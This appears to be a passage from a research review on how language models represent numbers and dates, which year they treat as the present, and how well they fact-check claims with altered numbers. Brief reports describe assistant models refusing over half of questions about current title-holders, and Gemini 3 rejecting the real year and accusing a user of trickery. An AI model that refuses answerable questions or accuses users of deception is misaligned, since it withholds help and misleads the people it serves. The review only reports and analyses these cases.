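Heinzerling and Inui (2024) made more systematic changes in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They found directions in the internal values of Llama 2 13B that predicted the birth year the model would give for a person, and pushed the values along these directions. For the philosopher Karl Popper, who was born in 1902, pushing harder in one direction moved the model's answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012, while pushing the other way gave years in the 1880s. Across 100 people, the strength of the push and the year in the answer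 had an average rank correlation of 0.84.

The steps were uneven, especially for other quantities. Stronger pushes changed the answer for the population of the German town of Zittau from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then to 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model defaults to figures that are common in its training text, such as the populations of China and the world.

### Digits and ratios

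For numbers written as digits, the evidence is different. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B represent each digit separately, as a point on a circle. A digit t has the position

(cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

so 9 is next to 0. Probes that looked for these circles recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time. Probes that looked for the whole number on a single circle succeeded less than 1% of the time.

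Researchers tested whether Llama uses the circles by moving one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which should turn 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for a random replacement. It produced a number close to the intended one in about half of cases. So the circles affect the output, but they probably aren't the only way the model represents numbers.

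The layer where this digit code appears may depend on the task. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), when Gemma 2 2B added three-digit numbers, a circular arrangement of digits was visible at layer 25 but not at layer 15.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) measured the distances between a model's representations of different numbers instead of training probes to recover each value. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, these distances matched the differences between the numbers' logarithms much better than the plain differences. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The numbers' size on this scale explained 55% to 63% of the variation in distance, while their number of digits explained only 8% to 15%.

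These accounts predict different errors:

| Pair of values | Evenly spaced line | Logarithmic scale | Separate digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 and 2000 | Hard to tell apart | Very hard | Easy, as every digit differs |
| 2011 and 2021 | Easier | Very hard | Harder, as only one digit differs |
| 10 and 20 | As easy as 2011 and 2021 | Easy | As hard as 2011 and 2021 |

Errors in arithmetic fit the digit account best. The sum 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and Levy and Geva note that models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of Llama's wrong answers had one wrong digit, often not the last. When asked to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in a single digit, Llama was wrong 6% of the time when they differed in the units, 3% for the tens and 8% for the hundreds, so a larger gap didn't reliably help.

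Rough comparisons can fit the logarithmic account. Cacioli asked Llama questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" was larger, and it answered reliably only when the two quantities differed by at least about 20%. Mistral did not show this pattern. The years 1998 and 2011 differ by less than 1%, so a model that relied only on such rough comparisons could hardly tell them apart.

The results on dates conflict less with the digit account than they seem to, because Gurnee and Tegmark, like Heinzerling and Inui, studied the dates that a model associates with a name, while Levy and Geva studied numbers written in the prompt. To answer a question such as "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?", the model has to process the written year and then relate it to what it has stored about each president. A digit error would affect the first step, and an imprecise position on a line would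 affect the second. In TimeStress, models preferred nearby wrong years far more often than distant ones, which suggests that most of those errors came from the second step.

An orderly arrangement of numbers inside a model can also have little effect on its output. Cacioli found the clearest logarithmic scale in the later layers, but moving values along it there had only 1.2 times the effect of moving them in random directions, compared with 4.1 times in early layers. The models also represented durations on a logarithmic scale, yet they did no better than chance at judging which of two was longer. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues found that GPT-2 arranges start years in order around a curve, but removing the dimensions that contain the curve hardly changed its predictions.

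### What patching adds to a swap test

A swap test shows whether changing the year changes the output. Patching can also show which parts of the model cause the change, which can help explain a failure. If a model names the same club for Ronaldo in 2010 and 2020, a researcher can check whether the year altered the representation of "Ronaldo". If it didn't, the model isn't using the year there, but if it did, the problem is probably in a later step or in the stored fact.

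But patching can't show that the stored fact is right, so researchers need an answer key for it as much as for an ordinary swap test. Niwa and colleagues studied only facts for which the models already gave correct answers for at least two different years. A model that wrongly associated Ronaldo with Barcelona in 2020 could use the same two routes to reach that answer. GPT-2 actually makes this kind of error with wars that "ended in the year 1732". The year strongly affects its prediction through a well-understood circuit, but the prediction is still wrong.

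A more basic objection is that ablation and patching can disturb more than the part under study. When researchers set a head's output to zero, later layers may receive values unlike any they received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Copying values from a minimal pair is less disruptive, because the model produced them for almost the same sentence. Pushing values along a chosen direction is riskier. When Heinzerling and Inui changed a person's birth year in Llama 2 13B, the year of death usually moved too, with a correlation of 0.68. This could be reasonable, since people live for a limited time. But in Llama 2 7B, the average effect on properties they weren't trying to change was 0.53, not far below the 0.65 for the properties they were trying to change.

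Ablation can also make a part look less important than it is, because other parts may compensate for its removal. Park and colleagues found several "backup" heads in Llama that appeared in some of the circuits for facts that change over time, so removing only the two main heads may understate the whole group's effect.

The best way to check a claim that a circuit performs a task is to test the model with little else intact, test it again with the circuit removed, and compare the results with a control. The greater-than circuit has the strongest support here, since GPT-2 performs the task with little else intact and fails without it. The evidence for temporal heads is weaker. Removing them does selective but mostly modest damage, and the circuits that contain them only partly reproduce the models' behaviour, with an average score of 55 out of 100 in Llama 2 for facts that change over time.

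## Which year does a model take to be the present?

"Who is the president of the USA?" names no year, so the answer depends on which year the model treats as the present. A language model has no clock, so it can infer the year only from its training text, which stops at a cutoff date, and from any date in the prompt. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues measured a model's present year from the verb tense it uses after a given year and from its answer when asked what year it is. Once developers have trained a model as an assistant, both methods give a year close to the end of its training data. But most attempts to change one of these years barely change the other.

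### Verb tense after a year

The first test uses the prompt "In [year] there" and changes only the year. After "In 1960 there" the next word should be "was" or "were", and after "In 2045 there" it should be "will". For each year y from 1950 to 2050, the researchers add up

past(y) = P(was) + P(were)

non-past(y) = P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

The model's implied present is the first year for which non-past(y) is larger than past(y). Present and future verbs count together because "In 2025 there is" could continue with "an election scheduled". The five words received over 90% of the probability on average in every model tested, so the test leaves out little of it.

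The researchers tested 13 base models this way, which have not been trained as assistants. The implied year differed from the training cutoff year by 0.85 years on average. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data ended in December 2023, the implied year was 2022. Adding a month to the prompt lowered the average error to 0.75 years. More than half of that error came from OLMo 2 7B, whose implied date was January 2029.

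An earlier method did much worse, with an average error of 2.71 years. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁) ]

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured a model's perplexity on each month's versions. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts the text better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. They took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's "effective cutoff".

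Almost all of the gap between the methods comes from newer models. On the five models with a cutoff in 2020, the perplexity method was off by only six months. On the eight with a cutoff in 2023, it was off by 4.1 years on average, compared with 1.1 for the verb test. Cheng and colleagues traced this to the many old copies of Wikipedia articles in recent collections of web pages, which remain because the filters that remove duplicates miss versions that differ slightly. The RedPajama model's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model fits the versions from 2019 best. The perplexity method therefore measures which version of a source the model has learned best rather than which year it takes to be the present, so it seems a little unfair to count the whole difference as error.

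The figure of 0.85 also looks less impressive next to a simple baseline. All the cutoffs fall in 2020 or 2023, so guessing 2023 for every model would give an average error of only 1.15 years. The verb test's complete separation of the two groups is better evidence for it. The test gave 2019 or 2020 for all five older models and a year from 2021 to 2024 for all eight newer models.

### When facts replace the year

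The shift from past to present verbs also appeared with other openings, such as "In the magic show in [year], there magically". It disappeared when the prompt named an event instead of a year. OLMo 2 models with a 2023 cutoff still favoured the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to an event in 2026. Past verbs dominated for all 29 events tested, whether the event came before or after the cutoff.

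The models were also asked for the latest holder of 18 titles that change hands, such as host of the Winter Olympics. PyeongChang, for example, was the right answer from 2018 to 2021. The base models gave the answer that was current in 2023 only 4% of the time, a once correct but outdated answer 81% of the time, and an invalid one 15% of the time. The assistant versions refused to answer more than half of these questions, but the answers they gave were closer to the cutoff.

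The same model can therefore use verb tenses as if it were 2023 but name office-holders from several years earlier. Similarly, Hossain and colleagues found that small models often prefer the old holder of a post even if they have learned the new one, probably because someone who left office years ago has had more time to appear in text.

### How closely the verbs follow the training text

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo 2 models, so the researchers could check where the implied year comes from. These models learn first from a large collection of web text and then from a smaller, more selective one. In a sample of each collection, the researchers counted the verbs that came directly after "In [year] there". They also made a looser count of every sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the five verbs. Applying the verb test to the counts gives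 a year for the text itself:

| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase in the text | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same sentence in the text | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |

All four years move later in the second stage. The researchers compared the tenses year by year using cross-entropy, which is lower when one set of probabilities predicts another better. Cross-entropy between the exact-phrase counts and the models was 0.34 to 0.36, compared with 0.48 to 0.74 for a baseline that ignored the year and used only how common each tense is overall. The looser counts matched less well, at 0.61 to 0.78, but they also beat their own baseline.

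The year in a three-word phrase therefore predicts much of the model's choice of tense. It is harder to say how much remains unexplained, because cross-entropy stays above zero even for a perfect match unless the outcomes are certain. The advantage over the baseline was also smaller in the second stage, at only 0.12 for the 7B model.

### Asking for the year

The second test uses ten prompts that ask for the current year, such as "As of today, what is the year?" for assistants and "Today, the year is" for base models. The result is the average of the years in the answers.

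Base models do not consistently take one year to be the present. For OLMo 2 1B at the end of pretraining, the average predicted year was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. For the 7B model, the average was 2016. We should expect this from a model that continues text, because a page containing "Today, the year is" could date from any year or come from a novel.

The answer becomes consistent during supervised fine-tuning, the first step in making an assistant, in which a model learns from example conversations. After this step, both models answered 2023 to every prompt, and the probability of the chosen year rose from about 6% to between 50% and 60%.

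To find out what in the conversations caused this, the researchers retrained OLMo 2 1B on altered versions of them. When they removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave the same year each time, but that year was now 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, the model answered 2223. Fine-tuning thus seems to teach the model to give one consistent answer, and the years in the examples seem to determine which answer it gives.

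### A direction for the year

The model also seems to use different internal processes for the two tests. For the verb test, the researchers used a narrower form of activation patching on OLMo 2 7B. They trained a procedure to find a single direction (a one-dimensional subspace) in the model's internal values, then copied only the part along that direction from a run with one year into a run with another. If the direction carries the information the model needs to choose the tense, copying that part from "In 1850, there" into "In 2300, there" should change the verb to the past tense.

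The procedure found such a direction at the last token of the year in layers 4 to 22. (OLMo 2 splits 2002 into 200|2, so the last token is the final digit.) Three controls support this result. A random direction gave the expected tense for only 14% of pairs, and those were the pairs in which the tense wasn't supposed to change. The procedure found nothing in a model with random weights, so it can't create a direction out of noise. Copying from phrases without a number, such as "In Amsterdam there", succeeded at most 46% of the time in any layer.

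Copying from numbers that aren't years often worked, though. The researchers copied values from the number in sums such as "7 * 8 + 1945 is" into the sentence about a year. In five of the early layers, the verb took the tense that suits 1945 in 91% to 100% of cases. The success rate fell to 72% by layer 16 and 35% by layer 20. So in early layers the direction probably represents the size of a four-digit number, whatever its use, and only later layers distinguish dates from other numbers. But all the numbers in the sums were below 2023, so this control only tested changes towards the past tense.

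For the direct question, the researchers set the output of parts of the model to zero, five layers at a time. The position that mattered most was often the first token of the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time. The other important positions and layers differed between "What is the current year?" and "Current year:". The researchers conclude that the model has no consistent mechanism for answering the direct question, and that the direct question and the verb test don't share a mechanism. The claim that they don't share a mechanism needs other support, because a direct question contains no year token that could matter, and removing five layers at once is imprecise.

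### Attempts to change the year

Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers tried three ways to make versions of OLMo 2 1B treat a chosen year as the present. They stated the year in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. They fine-tuned the model on conversations with shifted years. They also edited a small part of the model's weights to install either a new answer to the direct question or new pairings of years and tenses.

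| Method | Direct answer matches the target | Verb test matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, standard fine-tuning | 50.7% of 351 years | 1.4% of 351 years |
| System prompt, fine-tuned with a dated system prompt | 94.6% of 351 years | 1.7% of 351 years |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 7 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Weight edit for the direct answer | 8 of 8 models | 0 of 8 models |
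| Weight edit for verb tense | 0 of 8 models | 5 of 8 models |

The 351 target years run from 1900 to 2250. The verb test gave a year between 2019 and 2030 regardless of what the system prompt stated. A success rate of 1.7% corresponds to six target years, so these successes were for years close to the one the model would have given anyway.

Fine-tuning on shifted years did a little better than the table suggests. On the verb test, the result was one year off for a target of 2041 and three years off for 2017, but it stayed at 2020 and 2022 for targets of 1988 and 2223, respectively. The edits for verb tense brought the result within six years of every target, but the model still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year. These edits used sentences like "During 1950 she", so they trained nearly the same association that the verb test measures.

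The results for system prompts vary a lot between models. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tested newer models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families:

| Model | Direct answer matches | Verb test matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The researchers interpret this as a failure of prompting across model families, because no model's verbs follow the stated year as reliably as the best direct answers do. But the scoring counts only exact matches, and a model that ignored the prompt would match about one target in 351. Qwen3.5 27B matched more than half, so the stated year clearly affects its verbs. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, because Qwen3.5 2B scored 36.2% and the larger 9B model scored almost zero.

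### Does verb tense measure a belief about the present?

One could reply that the verb test measures the age of the training text and not anything the model takes to be true. A base model continues documents, and a document that contains "In 2015 there" may come from 2010 or from 2023. A perfect predictor would allow for both, so that roughly

P(past | y) = share of texts with "In y there" that someone wrote after year y

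The implied present is then the first year for which fewer than half of these texts were written after that year. This would explain why it often falls a year or two before the cutoff. By December 2023, for example, people had had little time to write about 2022 in the past tense.

This reply seems largely right for base models, and the counts from the training text support it. It is less convincing for an assistant with a date in its system prompt. If the prompt gives the year as 2041 and the model writes that "in 2030 there will be" an election, the sentence is wrong, whether or not the model has anything we would call a belief.

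However, most of the 351 target years are a poor test of this. For a model whose training text runs to 2023, it is reasonable to treat a prompt that puts the present in 1988 as false or fictional, and to keep describing 2010 in the past tense. A realistic test would use a date a few years after the cutoff. There is little evidence on such dates, but the models do somewhat better on them. When the system prompt gave the year as 2029, both tests on OLMo 2 1B gave 2029. When it gave 2041, the direct answer was correct or two years off, depending on the version, but the verb test gave 2024.

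The tests may disagree because they measure two things that a model learns separately. It learns which verbs go with which years from billions of sentences, and it learns what to answer when someone asks for the date from a much smaller set of conversations. Training doesn't require these to agree, and changing one leaves the other in place. The model may therefore not store the current year as a single fact, so "the model knows what year it is" is too vague a conclusion to draw from either test.

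Most of this evidence comes from one opening phrase in English and from open models with at most 27 billion parameters. The work on fine-tuning and editing used a single model with 1 billion parameters.

### Deployed models with a supplied date

Companies tell their assistants the date instead of relying on training. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation.

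Giving a model the current date doesn't tell it what is true on that date, though. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, points out that the prompt for Opus 4.6 also had to state that Donald Trump was the current president, because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose training data runs to January 2026. Willison (2026) later quoted a passage from the Claude Opus 5 prompt about how Anthropic suspended and then restored access to two other models in June and July 2026. The passage explains that these events came after Opus 5's training data ended.

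Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 without internet access in November 2025, the model rejected 2025 as the current year and accused him of trickery. It accepted the date once it could search the web.

Giving the date in the system prompt wasn't always enough either. The blog post *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a prompt that gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning trace, the model placed this date in the future and treated a newsletter about recent events as fiction. A post from February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, gives similar examples. The model correctly named Pete Hegseth when asked who led the US Department of War, but in its trace it had described search results from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". The post adds that the model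 nearly always reached a reasonable answer.

These are individual users' reports about one model from 2025, so they don't show how common the problem was. But they do show a failure that neither test would catch. A model can repeat the supplied date, and even answer correctly, while its reasoning treats the date as hypothetical.

### The date as a hidden edit

A supplied date can also change answers that have nothing to do with time. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran nine open models on standard tests, putting each date in 2024 in the system prompt in turn. Accuracy differed between the best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 14 on school maths problems. These figures compare the extremes of a whole year, so they exaggerate the typical effect, and no date was consistently better than another. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing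 the date made accuracy vary about as much as rewording the system prompt.

Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on four benchmarks and looked at individual questions instead of totals. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 turned a right answer into a wrong one, or the reverse, on a median of 6.6% of questions. Total accuracy moved by only about 2 points because most of these changes cancelled out. Moving the date by one day changed the result on 4.3% of questions.

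This matters for swap tests because they compare individual answers. If a researcher runs the original questions on Monday and the edited ones on Tuesday, some answers may change because the system prompt has a new date. The researcher may not see that date. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 received the current date from OpenAI's servers even though they had left the system prompt empty. With open models, researchers can avoid this by setting one date for every run and reporting it, but none of the eleven common evaluation tools that Zahran and colleagues checked does this by default.

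## Do models notice when a claim's number contradicts the evidence?

In this section, factual consistency means agreement with a source. The model receives a claim together with the evidence and only has to compare the two, so it doesn't need to have stored the fact. Models from 2025 usually rejected claims whose numbers were clearly wrong, but some also rejected many claims whose numbers were right. A test that contains only false claims can't detect this second kind of error.

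### Real claims with changed numbers

The most detailed test is *NumPert*, which Peter Aarnes and Vinay Setty published in 2025. Its claims come from *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 15,514 claims with quantities or dates that 45 fact-checking organisations had judged. About 58% of the claims are false, 19% are true and the rest are "conflicting". False claims outnumber true ones because fact-checkers tend to pick dubious claims.

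Matching the numbers isn't always enough to judge these claims. One states that US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. The evidence contains both figures, but the increase would affect only 8 million households, so the claim is false.

NumPert leaves out the conflicting claims and uses 260 true and 604 false ones. A program changes their numbers in six ways, and the researchers checked the results by hand:

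| Change | Original | Version that stays true | Version that becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits to words | $300,000 | three hundred thousand dollars | three hundred and thirty thousand dollars |
| Approximation | 1,025 dollars | about 1000 dollars | about 1200 dollars |
| Range | 25 percent | between 20 and 30 percent | between 30 and 40 percent |
| Random replacement | 100,000 | none | 423,823 |
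| Masking | 100,000 | none | ###### |
| Negative sign | 4% | none | -4% |

The program adds negative signs only to percentages, so this change applies to 51 true claims, compared with 170 to 213 for each of the other kinds of change. Claims that were originally false stay false after every change.

The main results cover GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Qwen3 32B. The researchers ran Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen both with and without a reasoning trace, which makes 11 versions in total. Every prompt asked for a verdict of true or false. The prompts included either no examples, one true and one false claim as examples, or six examples of changed claims.

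### Which changes did models catch?

These are the percentages of false claims, made by altering true ones, that the models rejected when the prompt had no examples. The Gemini column is for the version without reasoning.

| Change | All 11 versions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement | 79–97 | 89.2 | 96.7 |
| Approximation | 68–95 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| Range | 75–93 | 92.0 | 93.1 |
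| Digits to words | 56–86 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| Negative sign | 25–63 | 33.3 | 54.9 |
| Masking | 11–26 | 19.7 | 25.8 |

Random replacements were among the easiest changes to catch, probably because the new number is often several times too large or too small. False numbers written as words were harder to catch. The program makes them only 10% too high, and the model also has to match words in the claim to digits in the evidence.

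The abstract of NumPert reports drops in accuracy of up to 62% for leading commercial models, but the results include larger drops. With two examples in the prompt, GPT-4o accepted 86.5% of the unchanged true claims but rejected only 13.6% of the claims with masked numbers, a drop of 73 percentage points. All the drops of more than 60 points come from masking or negative signs, so the headline figure depends on whether claims changed in these ways really are false.

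### Are the masked and negative claims false?

A claim with its number hidden is unverifiable rather than false. One such claim is that a state government has bought more than "$#########" worth of vehicles. In its reasoning trace, Gemini treated the symbols as a placeholder, found that the evidence supported "more than $11 million", and called the claim true. The prompt didn't mention hidden numbers or offer a third verdict such as "cannot be verified".

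A masked claim contains no wrong number, so accepting one doesn't show that a model overlooks wrong numbers, though it is reasonable to want a fact-checking program to flag a missing number. The low scores are about what we would expect from a model that ignores the mask. GPT-5 rejected 23.8% of the true claims before any change and 19.7% of the masked ones.

The label is fairer for negative signs, since growth of -4% does contradict growth of 4%. But some percentages, such as unemployment rates, can't be negative, so a claim that gives one as -4% most likely contains a typing error. In their traces, the models often treated the sign as a misplaced hyphen. There are also just 51 claims, so each one changes the score by about two points.

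Some of the other labels are debatable too. To create approximations that should stay true, the program rounds dates to the nearest decade, which would turn 2016 into "about 2020". A model could reasonably reject that claim, although the manual check may have removed such cases.

### A leaning towards "false"

A model that called every claim false would score 100% in every row of the results above, and 70% on NumPert's unchanged claims, because 604 of the 864 are false. The label-preserving changes reveal such a leaning. These are the results for ranges, again without examples and, for Gemini, without reasoning:

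| Model | False ranges rejected | True ranges accepted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1% | 43.9% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 55.3% | 73.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 79.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5 | 92.0% | 73.4% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 91.0% | 77.7% | 84.3% |

Gemini rejected more false ranges than any of the other 10 versions in the study, but it had the lowest mean. GPT-4o-mini did worst on false ranges but had a better mean than GPT-4o.

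A simple model separates the two causes of a high score. Suppose that a language model judges a share k of the claims correctly from their numbers. On the rest, it answers "false" with probability b, whatever the number is. Then

false ranges rejected = k + (1 − k) b

true ranges accepted = k + (1 − k)(1 − b)

Adding the two lines gives

k = false ranges rejected + true ranges accepted − 1

Gemini has a k of 0.37 and a b of 0.89, while GPT-5 has a k of 0.65 and a b of 0.77. So GPT-5 seems to have judged nearly twice as many claims from the numbers as Gemini, although their scores on false ranges differ by only one point.

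A model's tendency to accept or reject claims can depend on how the number is expressed. Gemini accepted 82.7% of the unchanged true claims, compared with GPT-5's 76.2%, but it accepted far fewer when an approximation (60.7%) or a range (43.9%) replaced the exact figure, so it may have been too strict about inexact numbers. Llama 3.3 was similarly strict in *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026), where it called claims false if they involved any rounding, until the researchers told it to allow small differences.

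The mean can also hide a large gap between the two scores, since 100% and 40% have the same mean as 70% and 70%. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) therefore uses the lower score, which would be 43.9% for Gemini and 73.4% for GPT-5.

Random replacement has no version that stays true, but the unchanged claims allow a rough correction. GPT-5 rejected 23.8% of the true claims before anyone changed their numbers. If it rejects the same claims afterwards, the test counts those verdicts as correct even though the new number made no difference. A better measure of the number's effect is

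effect = changed claims rejected − unchanged true claims rejected

This is 65.4 points for GPT-5 (89.2 − 23.8) and 64.3 for GPT-4o-mini (78.9 − 14.6). NumPert instead compares the share of changed claims rejected with the share of unchanged claims accepted, which gives GPT-5 a gain of 13 points and GPT-4o-mini a loss of 7. On this evidence, the changed numbers affected the two models' verdicts about equally, and GPT-5 scored higher mainly because it rejected more true claims to begin with. (The correction is approximate because the program couldn't change every claim.)

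A model may also favour a particular word instead of a particular judgement. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tested in English leaned towards "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* also finds strong leanings in current models, towards "yes" in some and "no" in others. Researchers could check for this by asking half of the time whether it is true that the evidence contradicts the claim, so that the right answer for a claim with a wrong number is "true".

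### Training can create the same leaning

A follow-up study produced such a leaning by accident. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, trained versions of Qwen3 8B on claims from QuanTemp, with and without changed numbers. They then tested each version on other claims from the same dataset. The means are calculated from their results for ranges:

| Training | False ranges rejected | True ranges accepted | Mean |
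|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 85.3% | 83.8% |
| Unchanged claims only | 9.5% | 95.3% | 52.4% |
| Unchanged claims and random replacements | 93.7% | 18.4% | 56.1% |
| Unchanged claims and all six kinds of change | 95.8% | 93.2% | 94.5% |

A model trained on unchanged claims was about 96% accurate on both true and false claims in ordinary fact-checks. But it accepted nearly every range, right or wrong, so its verdicts hardly depended on the figures. Adding claims with randomly replaced numbers to the training made the model too likely to reject claims instead. Changed numbers appeared only in false claims in its training data, so it learned to treat numbers in general as a sign that a claim was false. On a test with only false ranges, it would have scored almost as high as the version trained on all six kinds of change.

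The version trained on all six kinds did more than recognise edited text. It was 7.5 points more accurate than the untrained model when the new number was within 10% of the original, but only 2.9 points more accurate when the numbers differed by over 100%. If it had only learned to spot signs of editing, we would expect the biggest gains where the edit was most obvious.

A dataset with few true claims can hide this improvement. Of the 16,460 original and changed claims in a Spanish test set, 95.8% were false, so always answering "false" would score 95.8%. The untrained model scored 96.4% and the trained one 97.4%. But on the 717 true claims that the changes made false, the untrained model scored 73.7% and the trained one 97.1%. The 73.7% figure is uncertain because the untrained model gave a usable verdict on only 175 of these claims.

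### Examples in the prompt

NumPert tests a prompt with examples of changed claims, such as "Saturn has 789 moons" next to evidence that Saturn has 274, but reports accuracy for this prompt only for Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The examples helped a lot with the hardest changes. With them, Qwen without reasoning rejected 67.6% of masked claims, up from 16.4%, and Gemini with reasoning rejected 88.2% of negative claims, up from 58.8%.

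But the correct verdict in all six examples was "false", so some of this improvement could be a stronger leaning. Gemini with reasoning also became less willing to accept unchanged true claims, and its score on those fell from 71.5% to 63.1%. The results for ranges are mixed:

| Version | False ranges rejected | True ranges accepted | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 80.3 → 89.4% | 62.2 → 44.4% | 71.3 → 66.9% |
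| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 87.6 → 94.6% | 78.2 → 66.9% | 82.9 → 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1 → 94.7% | 43.9 → 53.2% | 68.5 → 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 90.4 → 91.0% | 61.7 → 54.8% | 76.1 → 72.9% |

All four versions rejected more false ranges, but only Gemini without reasoning improved overall. The examples would have been a better guide if they had included changed claims that were still true.

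Ordinary examples can have the opposite effect. After seeing one true and one false example with no changed numbers, Llama 3.3 accepted more true ranges (85.6%, up from 70.2%) but rejected fewer false ones (58.0%, down from 82.4%).

### Reasoning traces and longer evidence

Reasoning helped the models compare ranges. The mean score rose by about 12 points for Qwen and by about 8 points for both DeepSeek and Gemini. Reasoning also raised Qwen's score on false numbers written as words from 58.8% to 78.2%. But on claims with negative signs, Qwen's score fell by 9 points and DeepSeek's by 7, perhaps because a model that reasons has more opportunity to explain the sign away.

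The researchers attribute some errors to "overthinking". One changed claim states that a politician's decision cost about 34,000 veterans their health insurance, while the evidence gives 23,000 at most. Qwen noticed the difference but kept reasoning for nearly 7,000 tokens, repeated "23,000" 198 times and gave the wrong verdict. When the prompt included the examples of changed claims, it rejected the claim after about 200 tokens.

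Qwen's reasoning traces averaged 876 tokens when its verdict was wrong and 397 when it was right. Gemini's averaged 38% longer for wrong verdicts than for right ones. This doesn't show that long reasoning causes errors, because difficult claims could lead to both.

The finding that longer evidence lowers accuracy has the same problem, because claims with long evidence may be more complicated and the researchers didn't vary the length of the evidence for the same claim. For approximations, Qwen's prompts averaged 2,159 tokens when it was wrong and 1,304 when it was right. For Gemini, the difference in prompt length across all changes was only 3%. Adding irrelevant text to the same evidence would be a better test of whether length matters.

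Traces can also show that a model reached the right verdict for a bad reason. With the examples in the prompt, the model in some traces ignored the mask and rejected the claim because of a small, unrelated discrepancy. Competitions have also started to score more than the verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) notes that an earlier contest on QuanTemp mainly scored whether systems gave the right verdict. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a new version that also scores how well systems rank reasoning traces.

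### Results for newer models

The follow-up by Aarnes and Setty also tested GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2026, without examples. The GPT-5 means below come from NumPert, which used a slightly different selection of claims:

| Change | False claims rejected, GPT-5.4 Pro | True claims accepted, GPT-5.4 Pro | Mean, GPT-5.4 Pro | Mean, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 93.4% | 82.4% | 87.9% | 82.7% |
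| Approximation | 92.7% | 77.0% | 84.9% | 84.4% |
| Digits to words | 86.1% | 81.4% | 83.7% | 81.7% |

The newer model did somewhat better on ranges and about the same on the other two changes. It rejected 90.1% of random replacements, but only 39.2% of claims with a negative sign and 17.0% of masked ones.

Aarnes and Setty emphasise that their trained Qwen3 8B outscored GPT-5.4 Pro, 97.7% to 74.0%, on true claims that had been edited to make them false. Most of that gap comes from two kinds of edit: masking numbers with # signs and making them negative. Without these edits, the scores are about 97% and 90%. Qwen3 8B had also trained on the same kinds of edits, while GPT-5.4 Pro received no explanation of what the # signs meant.

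The follow-up also casts some doubt on the low figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the follow-up, the model accepted 74.3% of true ranges, compared with 43.9% in NumPert, or 61.7% with reasoning. Aarnes and Setty don't explain the difference, but they regenerated the changed claims and excluded answers that didn't follow the required format, about 16% of Gemini's answers on claims that stayed true. How often a model accepts true ranges may therefore depend a lot on how researchers write the ranges and treat unusable answers.

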